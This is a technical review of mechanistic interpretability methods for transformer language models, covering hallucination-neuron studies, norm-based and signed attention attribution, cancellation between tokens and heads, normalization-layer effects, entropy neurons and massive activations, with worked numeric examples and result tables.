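In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined three easily confused claims about H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The claims are that the neurons' scores predict hallucination, that changing the neurons changes the model's behaviour, and that hallucination is located in them.

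There is good evidence for the **prediction** of false answers from a few neurons. Using two to nine neurons out of 348,160, Cavus and colleagues' classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.97 on three question-answering datasets. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is chance.) Cavus and colleagues report a larger margin than the original study on two datasets, but the margins are not comparable because theirs is AUROC above chance and the original's is accuracy above that of random neurons.

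Prediction may not extend to very different tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six domains, including law, finance and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Their formula multiplies the activation by the length of the output vector without taking an absolute value or dividing by the layer's output. They still call it CETT, so comparing published results requires checking each paper's formula.

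**Effect** has weaker support, and the size depends on what researchers measure. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, doubled them, and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
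| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Both changes are statistically significant relative to the unmodified model. In Gemma, however, the result differed by only 1.0 point from zeroing random neurons. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from zeroing the selected ones.

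The direction of the effect is also surprising, since suppressing neurons that cause false answers should not make a model less accurate. If the neurons drive over-compliance, that could explain the drop, because suppressing them may make the model refuse more often and the scoring counted refusals as wrong, but doubling the neurons' output also lowered accuracy.

Two other experiments don't settle the question. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed their neurons in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, used per-neuron CETT to find neurons associated with errors in each part of a citation. Zeroing them in Qwen2.5 32B raised the accuracy of titles from 76.3% to 82.8% and of author names from 17.5% to 23.7%, but lowered it for years and venues. Each condition had about 100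 citations, so each of these gains is only about six citations. Multiplying the title neurons by four cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but author accuracy also fell to zero, which looks like general damage. The random control tested only zeroing, so it cannot rule this out.

**Location** has the least support. Of the 22 neurons Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron the classifier left out. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated neurons more or less arbitrarily. When the researchers resampled the training data, two selections shared an average of 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. With an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the same neurons ranked at the top. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

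The score may cause some of this correlation. All neurons in a layer share the same divisor, so their scores rise together when the layer's output is small. Repeating the analysis with undivided output norms would show how much of the correlation remains.

### How to test for sign cancellation

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons oppose one another, but evidence from a different behaviour suggests that they might. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), ablating the top 50 neurons, ranked by unsigned change in activation, had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the additional neurons had the opposite effect on the behaviour.

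To test prediction, researchers could train three classifiers on the same answers. One would use per-neuron CETT, another the undivided output norm, and the third the signed activation times the length of the output vector. Each neuron's sign convention is arbitrary but fixed within a model, so a linear classifier can still learn from the sign. If the signed version predicted best, the sign would carry information about hallucination that CETT discards. If CETT clearly beat the undivided norm, its classifier would probably be using the size of the layer's whole output as well as individual neurons.

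To measure the neurons' effect, researchers could use the logit of the false answer minus the logit of the true one. They would use direct logit attribution to sort the selected neurons into those that raise this difference and those that lower it. They would then ablate each group separately, both groups together, and, for comparison, random neurons from the same layers with similar output norms. If the two groups have large but opposite effects, ablating both together could change the difference very little.

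## Checking attention: weights, value vectors and cancellation between tokens

A neuron writes one vector multiplied by one number, but an attention head adds up vectors from every token position it can attend to. Leaving out biases, the head writes $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ is token $j$'s transformed vector. The softmax makes the weights $A_{ij}$ positive and sum to 1, but they are shares of the output only if every transformed vector has the same length and direction. A token with a weight of 0.6 can contribute almost nothing if its transformed vector is short, or partly cancel the other tokens' contributions if its vector points against them.

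### From weights to norms

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring a token by the length of its transformed vector multiplied by its attention weight, $\|A_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of by the weight alone. This norm-based analysis gives a low score to a token that receives a lot of attention but has a transformed vector close to zero.

Such tokens are common in BERT. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that many heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that separators contributed little because their vectors were short. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the token that opens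 each input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

This supports a suggestion by Clark and colleagues that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing. The weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful still has to attend somewhere, and a token with a short vector adds little to the output. (The first token often has this role in newer models, and its extreme activations are a problem for normalization layers.)

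For ordinary tokens, weights and norms differ less. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths averaged 22% of their mean, so an attention weight is often a fair substitute for the norm.

The second experiment used a German-to-English translation model. The researchers matched each English word to the German word with the highest score and compared the matches with a reference alignment. They did this both for the English word the model had just read and for the one it was about to produce. The table gives the error rates, so lower is better.

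| English word matched | Layers | Attention weight | Norm of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just read | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Just read | Best | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| About to be produced | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| About to be produced | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |

Norms did better in every comparison, and the best layer beat one of two dedicated alignment programs, which had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. But norms were less reliable for choosing a layer. The layer with the largest average norm gave the best error rate for the word just read, 25.0, but its error rate for the word about to be produced was 83.0.

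### What the norm leaves out

Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their transformed vectors are (6, 0) and (−5.6, 1). The weighted vectors are (3, 0) and (−2.8, 0.5), with norms of 3.00 and 2.84. Their sum is (0.2, 0.5), which has a norm of 0.54, so the cancellation ratio (the norm of the sum divided by the sum of the norms) is 0.09. Both tokens look important by norm, although the head's output is small.

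Each token still matters because it offsets the other. If an analyst masks the first token, the softmax gives the second a weight of 1, and the head's output becomes (−5.6, 1), more than ten times as long as before.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, account for direction by measuring how close each token's vector is to the total. If $v_j$ is token $j$'s vector and $y$ is the sum, their method, ALTI, assigns token $j$ the share

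$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - v_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - v_k\|_1)}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The few dimensions in which transformers have unusually large values affect it less than they affect the Euclidean norm. The sum $y$ includes all the heads in a layer and the residual connection, which ALTI counts as part of the current token's own vector.

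If the token's own vector is (4, 4) and we ignore normalization, adding it to the two vectors above gives a total of (4.2, 4.5), whose coordinates sum to 8.7. The vector (3, 0) is at a distance of 5.7 from this total, so its score is 8.7 − 5.7 = 3.0. The vector (−2.8, 0.5) is at a distance of 11.0, which is more than 8.7, so its score is zero.

| Vector | Share of total norm | ALTI | Signed share |
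|---|---|---|---|
| Own vector (4, 4) | 49% | 73% | 92% |
| (3, 0) | 26% | 27% | 33% |
| (−2.8, 0.5) | 25% | 0% | −25% |

ALTI no longer attributes a quarter of the output to the opposing token, but it scores that token as if it were irrelevant. It also stops before the classifier, so its scores are the same for every class.

Even so, the correction made a large difference. Ferrando and colleagues compared norms with a version of ALTI that uses ordinary Euclidean distance, so the two methods differed only in the comparison with the total. They removed the highest-scoring words from texts and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews with BERT, the average drop was 0.29 for ALTI and 0.15 for norms. ALTI did better on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and also when they kept only the highest-scoring words.

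### Keeping the sign

ALTI-Logit, the method in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, applies direct logit attribution to each token's weighted vector, so it keeps the sign of the token's effect. By the middle layers, each position holds a mixture of several input words, so the method uses ALTI to divide each position's effect among those words. If two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and a word makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, the word receives 5 + 1 = 6.

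*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested this on verbs that must agree with their subjects. An earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as the right answer even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting these labels raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the highest-ranked subject token, so 1 is perfect.

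| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP with attention weights held fixed | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP, which also traces credit through the weights | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The unsigned gradient norm was close to chance on both Llama models. The best signed method depended on the model family, and the researchers could not explain why. A positive sign was also a poor guide to which token was the subject. For ALTI-Logit, classifying tokens by sign alone was right about a third of the time, compared with half for random scores. Many words other than the subject can raise a verb's logit, and these also get a positive sign.

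*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the state at every position into one vector per input token and passes each full vector through all the layers separately. To ensure the vectors still add up to the state, it holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed and replaces each activation function with a straight line through the origin. The classifier then turns each vector into a signed score, and the scores add up to the model's score for the class.

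On a sentiment dataset, masking the tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered BERT's accuracy to 40.8%, averaged over different amounts of masking. The figure was 57.7% for ALTI and 67.1% for GlobEnc, a norm-based method. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to DecompX's signed scores, because DecompX also includes the MLP layers and the classifier, which the other two leave out. Signs also depend on how a method handles biases. In an example from Modarressi and colleagues, leaving out the biases still ranked the tokens in the same order but changed which ones counted as positive.

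### Tracing why a head attends

The methods described so far mostly take the attention weights as given. Two methods from 2026 also trace where the weights come from, and cancellation arises in that step too.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which splits an attention head's pre-softmax score for a pair of positions into signed terms. The split is exact because the score is a product of the two positions' states, and each state is a sum of what earlier components wrote. ACC++ defines one term for each combination of an earlier component and a direction that the head uses to compare positions.

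A large term may still have no effect, because the softmax responds only to differences between scores. If two tokens have equal scores, adding 5 to both leaves their weights at 0.5, while adding 1 to the first alone raises its weight to 0.73. ACC++ therefore credits term $i$ for the attention on token $s$ in proportion to

$$p_s\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j p_j\, C_{ij}\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is token $j$'s attention weight and $C_{ij}$ is what the term adds to token $j$'s score. The bracket is zero when a term raises every score equally. ACC++ averages this quantity using integrated gradients, with scores of zero as the baseline. It then removes the highest-ranked terms one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

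On IOI prompts, this cut the average traced circuit in Gemma 2 2B from 7,086 connections under an earlier version of the method to 215, and in GPT-2 small from 639 to 154. Agreement with reference circuits stayed about the same. The earlier version used a linear approximation to the softmax and chose components and directions separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each change. In an automated test, a language model judged 63% of the signals interpretable in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma. Franco and colleagues choose the threshold by a rule of thumb, and their method does not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal.

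The selection-score recursion of Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, which they call UNPACK, works backwards from a logit. It divides each head's signed credit among the tokens and then among the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values. (The query and key are the two vectors whose match sets the attention score.) Each division makes an item's share $r_i / \sum_j r_j$, which becomes huge when the terms nearly cancel. UNPACK limits this by replacing the denominator with

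$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\ \beta \sum_j |r_j|\Big), \qquad \beta = 0.8.$$

The limit applies when the cancellation ratio is below $\beta$. With terms of +3 and −2.8, the plain shares are 15 and −14. The limit reduces them to 0.65 and −0.60, which add up to 0.04. This keeps the method stable but loses 96% of the net credit at that step. The correct name outranked the second mention of the repeated name on five of ten IOI prompts without the limit, and on all ten with $\beta$ at 0.1 or more.

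Chen and colleagues also measured the direction of the start token's vector in three GPT-2 small heads that copy the correct name. Its cosine similarity with the head's output averaged 0.08, compared with 0.93 for the correct name's vector. A version of UNPACK that accounts for this alignment ranked the correct name first on 97% of 100 prompts. A version that ignores alignment did so on 64%, or on 99% when the researchers excluded the start token from the ranking. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the aligned version ranked the correct name first on every prompt. All these tests used IOI, so they don't show how well the method works on other tasks.

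One of their experiments supports using unsigned scores. They measured the total size of what each component adds to later attention scores or MLP pre-activations, then removed that component from the inputs of those layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this size and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model. The researchers tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover a wide range of scores, which makes ranking easier. Still, size measured at the layers that receive a component's output can be a good guide to its overall importance, even though it doesn't show the direction of the effect.

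### Heads that oppose each other

Heads can also cancel one another, as in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, and "negative name mover" heads that write in the opposite direction. If four such heads add +3, +2, −2.5 and −1.5 to the logit of "Ann", the net is 1 out of a total magnitude of 9, a cancellation ratio of 0.11. Ranking the heads by magnitude would put one that lowers the logit of "Ann" second.

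*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these negative heads, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. To test how complete the account is, the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, as measured by comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the removal.

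The head therefore works against the right answer on IOI but lowers the model's loss overall. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that look only for components supporting an answer will miss such heads. A magnitude score finds them but doesn't distinguish them from the heads they oppose. Ablation is complicated because the negative heads also respond to what the name movers write, so removing a name mover weakens the negative heads too.

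### Two ratios to compute before ranking

Before ranking tokens by the norms of their weighted vectors, an analyst should compute the cancellation ratio of those vectors for each head and position. If the ratio is low, the analyst should use signed shares or effects on a chosen logit instead of the norms. It is best to compute the ratio before combining heads, because a token that adds (3, 0) through one head and (−3, 0) through another has a combined norm of zero.

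The ratio can be high even when the choice of tokens matters little. If all the transformed vectors share a large common part, such as a bias, the head outputs that part whatever it attends to, because the weights add up to 1. Subtracting the average transformed vector from each one and recomputing the norms shows how much of the output depends on where the head attends.

For heads, the ratio should use their signed effects on the output being studied, which may be one logit or the difference between two. The final normalization divisor is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ratio. The ratio should cover the heads in all layers, because separate ratios for each layer would miss cases where a negative head in layer 10 opposes a name mover in layer 9. When the ratio is low, the analyst should rank the heads that raise the output separately from those that lower it.

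## Checking normalization layers

Although the final normalization divisor drops out when an analyst compares heads on one input, it matters once the analyst removes a head, because it depends on what that head wrote. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the two common normalization layers are

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho} \odot \gamma, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon},$$

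$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j, \quad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and the Llama models use RMSNorm.

Only the division in a normalization layer is nonlinear. An analyst can fold the gain into the weight matrix applied to the normalized stream by replacing $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, and can fold in the bias and mean subtraction similarly. Without this step, a magnitude score can be misleading, because a write to a coordinate whose gain is near zero may be large in the stream but barely affect the next layer.

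### How the divisor links contributions

Suppose two components write (4, 0) and (0, 3), and RMSNorm has no gain and a negligible $\epsilon$. The stream is (4, 3), its root mean square is 3.54, and the normalized output is (1.13, 0.85). Without the first write, the stream is (0, 3), the root mean square falls to 2.12, and the output is (0, 1.41). The first component therefore lowered the second coordinate by 0.57 while writing nothing there. **Every contribution affects every coordinate through the divisor.**

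The second effect concerns direction. Multiplying $x$ by any positive number multiplies $\rho$ by the same number, so the output stays the same. The matrix of derivatives shows this too:

$$\frac{\partial\,(x/\rho)}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

Multiplying this matrix by $x$ gives zero, so **a small push along the stream's own direction has no effect on the layer that reads it.** (In LayerNorm, the same holds for the stream after subtracting its mean.) Two writes of equal size can therefore differ greatly in their immediate effect, depending on their angle to the stream. The push does make the stream longer, however, so later writes of the same size change its direction less.

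LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes any component that all the coordinates share. For example, a write of (5, 5, 5, 5) has length 10 but changes nothing in any layer that reads the stream through LayerNorm. RMSNorm keeps this component. In a LayerNorm model, an analyst should subtract each write's mean from its coordinates before computing output norms.

### Frozen and recomputed scales

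The usual way to keep contributions additive is to freeze the scale by treating the divisor as a constant. The table compares this with two alternatives, using the second coordinate of the example as the output.

| Write | Contribution with frozen scale | Gradient times write | Drop in output after removal, with recomputed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| (0, 3) | 0.85 | +0.54 | +0.85 |
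| Sum | 0.85 | 0 | 0.28 |

With the scale frozen, each term is one write's contribution to this particular output, and the terms add up to the output. Recomputing the scale instead gives the output that would have resulted if one component had written nothing and the others had written the same vectors. A gradient that includes the divisor approximates this recomputed output for small changes. In this example, the estimate is close for the first write and poor for the second.

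Direct logit attribution uses the frozen scale. With a final LayerNorm, component $c$ contributes

$$a_t(c) = \frac{(c - \bar{c}\,\mathbf{1}) \cdot (\gamma \odot w_t)}{\sigma}$$

to the logit of token $t$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c$'s coordinates and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The final bias adds $\beta \cdot w_t$ once, whatever the components wrote. For RMSNorm, $\bar{c}$ and the bias disappear and $\rho$ replaces $\sigma$.

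If $z$ is the logit without the bias term and $\sigma'$ is the divisor after removing $c$, the drop with a recomputed scale is

$$a_t(c) - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\big(z - a_t(c)\big).$$

The correction grows with the sum of the other contributions to the logit. If removing a head lowers the divisor by 1%, other contributions that total 100 rise by about 1, while contributions that total 3, as they might for the difference between two tokens' logits, rise by about 0.03. The frozen scale is therefore often a better approximation for logit differences than for single logits, and the softmax output depends only on those differences.

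*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) used direct logit attribution to study why Qwen2.5 7B Instruct often produces a word the prompt has forbidden. On prompts where that word was the obvious answer, the last MLP layer added 12.4 to its logit when the instruction failed and 9.7 when it worked. Attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Each prompt has its own normalization divisor, so a gap between groups of prompts could come from different divisors rather than from differences in what the layer wrote. Different divisors alone can't explain both results, because they would enlarge or shrink the MLP and attention terms together, and here the MLP term was larger in failures while the attention term was smaller.

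All of this assumes the **pre-norm** design, in which each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the original, $x^{l+1} = x^l + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x^l))$. In the older **post-norm** design, which BERT uses, the normalization applies to the stream itself:

$$x^{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x^l + F(x^l)\big).$$

Every post-norm layer rescales the sum of its own output and all earlier outputs. For example, if a layer added (0, 3) to (4, 0), RMS normalization would rescale the sum to (1.13, 0.85), which has length 1.41. If the next layer's output had length 3, it would be about twice as long as everything before it combined. Raw output norms from different post-norm layers are therefore not comparable. To compare them, an analyst has to freeze the divisor in each later normalization, then apply those divisors and the learned gains to each output. Some models, including Gemma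 2, also normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, and for these the score should use the normalized output.

### Neurons that act through the scale

A component can change the output probabilities through the normalization divisor even if it contributes nothing directly to any token's logit. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 1, 0), and the logits of two tokens are its first and second coordinates after RMSNorm. The logits are then 1.64 and 0.55, and the first token has a probability of 75%. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 6) to the stream, its direct logit attribution is zero for both tokens, because neither logit uses the third coordinate. But the divisor more than doubles, so the logits shrink to 0.77 and 0.26, and the first token's probability falls to 62%.

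*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that trained models contain neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output distribution. The paper searched the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small for neurons with unusually long output vectors and little effect on the relative sizes of the logits. It measured that effect by taking the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's vector, then computing the variance across the vocabulary. If the variance is low, the neuron moves all the logits by similar amounts, which by itself barely changes the softmax output.

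Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so neurons with long output vectors probably do something useful. To find out how they act, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value. The difference between the two results shows how much of the effect comes from changing the divisor.

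The test compared six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the entropy neurons' effect, leaving only a small fraction in some cases. The share of the effect passing through the normalization scale was about 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

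The neurons can write large vectors with little direct effect on the logits because the output matrix maps some directions to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed GPT-2 small's output matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero around the 755th, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions from there on. Dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes activations, may help produce these weak directions. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had much weaker directions at the bottom of the list.

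One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. When a passage repeats 100 tokens exactly, the model becomes very sure of the next token. In tests on such passages, preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first copy reduced the output entropy on the second copy by up to 70%.

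Size is the better guide for these neurons because a ranking by output norm would probably include them, while direct logit attribution would place them near the bottom. But size doesn't show what they do. An analyst who finds a large write with a small direct effect should rerun the ablation with the final divisor held fixed. If the ablation's effect mostly disappears, the component works mainly through the final scale. If the effect persists for a component in an earlier layer, later layers probably respond to the write.

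*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used weight norms and the variance measure to pick ten entropy neurons in each model, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The two sets overlapped heavily and the neurons' weights had similar statistics, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. The evidence doesn't establish this, because neurons with unchanged weights can still have different activations. Running the fixed-divisor ablation on both versions would test the conclusion directly.

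### Removing LayerNorm altogether

Freezing the scale would cause no error in a model with a constant divisor. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) converted all four sizes of GPT-2 into such models. They replaced one LayerNorm's divisor with its average over many tokens, trained briefly until the loss settled, and moved to the next. On text filtered to exclude tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, the final loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best model with LayerNorm. On unfiltered text, the largest converted model failed badly on a few sequences.

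The next test compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect, measured by subtracting a head's output from the final state and recomputing the normalization. It covered every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and used the logit of the correct next token. The error is the average absolute difference between the two measures as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect.

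| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero result follows from the algebra, because dividing by a constant makes the two measures identical. The 49% result is more informative because it shows that a frozen scale can be far off for single heads in an ordinary model. But it probably overstates the problem for logit differences, since the test used single logits.

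Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, the gradient estimate of ablation. Normalization seemed a likely source of the method's errors because the gradient vanishes along the stream's own direction. Baroni and colleagues tested the stream before each block, where the method is known to do badly, on 480 IOI prompts. Compared with the fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm, the improvement averaged −0.026 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no clear difference. The errors must come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the network, and freezing the divisors is unlikely to fix a poor gradient estimate of a large change.

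Comparing the converted models with the originals also confirms that entropy neurons work through LayerNorm. Replacing the activation of each of the top three with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original, although the researchers suspect that the disabled neurons are only part of the reason.

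### How relevance propagation treats the divisor

Methods that pass credit backwards through the network have to decide how much of it goes through the divisor. In the two-write example, the gradient credits were −0.54 and +0.54, which add up to zero although the output was 0.85. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that this happens in general. If $R(y_i)$ is the gradient-times-input credit at LayerNorm's outputs and $R(x_i)$ is the credit at its inputs, then, leaving out the gain and bias,

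$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the total credit passes through the layer. Individual inputs can still receive large credits, but these cancel, so they are no longer shares of the output.

To fix this, Ali and colleagues freeze the divisor during the backward pass, with one call to `detach()` in the code of each normalization layer. The layer is then linear, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that ordinary gradient times input gives the desired credits. Ali and colleagues also tried freezing the attention weights, and they tested each change alone. They started from an empty text or molecule, restored the parts in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way,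 so a higher average is better.

| Parts held constant | IMDb film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Hate speech in tweets | Drug molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Normalization divisors | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Freezing only the normalization divisors gave better input rankings than freezing only the attention weights on all nine datasets in the study. Freezing both gave little further improvement.

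*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule a theoretical basis. A linear approximation of the normalization at the current input leaves nearly all the relevance in a constant term that belongs to no input. Expanding around zero instead, and either discarding the constant term or dividing it evenly, passes each coordinate's relevance back unchanged, so the calculation can skip the normalization layer.

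*HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, still uses this rule. It freezes the divisors and stops with an error if any normalization layer runs without the change. This check matters because a single missed layer can wipe out the total credit. Users of other libraries can look for missed layers by comparing the sum of the credits just before and just after each normalization layer.

Freezing the divisor also leaves out any effect that passes through the scale, so relevance propagation will attribute very little to entropy neurons, just as direct logit attribution does. The attributions can sum exactly to the logit and still omit a component that halves the model's confidence.

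### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

A few values can also dominate raw sizes in the stream. **Massive activations** are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, usually including the first token. **Outlier dimensions** are coordinates that are large at every token.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) traces massive activations through the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. One or two early layers, mostly MLP layers, write them to the residual stream. They stay there because a pre-norm model never rescales the stream, and the layers in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates. One or a few late layers then cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. If attention and MLP layers are counted separately, Llama 2 7B has 64 layers, and the massive activations appear at layer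 4 and disappear at layer 62. Qwen3 8B has 72 layers, and they appear at layer 14 and disappear at layers 70 and 72.

At these tokens, ranking layers by output norm puts those that create and remove the massive activations far ahead of the rest, although their writes to the affected coordinates nearly cancel by the end. In between, the activations make the token's normalized vector nearly constant, and attention heads can direct attention there when they have little to contribute. However, Sun and colleagues found that suppressing massive activations during training need not harm language modelling, so the model needs them much less than their size suggests.

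*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports values of about 400 in Llama 3.2 1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates. If one coordinate is 400 and the rest are about 1, the root mean square is 8.9, so normalization shrinks the others to about 0.11. A small write to one of those other coordinates therefore has about a ninth of the effect it would have at a token without the large value.

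The cause of a massive activation can be much smaller than the activation. Mao and colleagues found that a single coordinate of the normalized input to an early MLP layer controls the massive activation. In Llama 3.2 1B, this coordinate averages only about 8.8 at the affected tokens. When they filled the input with random numbers, the layer produced massive activations if the largest number was in that coordinate, but not if it was in either of two others. They found such a coordinate in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

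Older models have the same problem. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times the length at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500 in length.

Very large values can distort both average norms and cosine similarities. If a layer writes a vector of length 1,000 at the first of 50 tokens and vectors of length 5 at the other 49, its average output norm is 24.9, five times its typical size. If two layers write (20, 1) and (20, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.995, so an analyst who reads only the cosine would conclude that the layers agree, even though their second coordinates are exactly opposite.

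Before comparing the writes of adjacent layers, *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) drops the first token, sets the five coordinates with the largest average absolute contribution to zero, and subtracts each layer's average write over all tokens. The last step removes what a layer writes regardless of the input, which otherwise makes its writes at different tokens look alike.

The corrections can change the conclusion. In Phi-3-mini, adjacent layers write against each other only in the corrected measurement. Gemma 2B shows some of the clearest opposition after correction but hardly any in the raw values. In OLMo 1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan fed a layer random vectors with the same statistics as the previous layer's writes. The layer strengthened them when the outlier dimensions were present and weakened them after the corrections.

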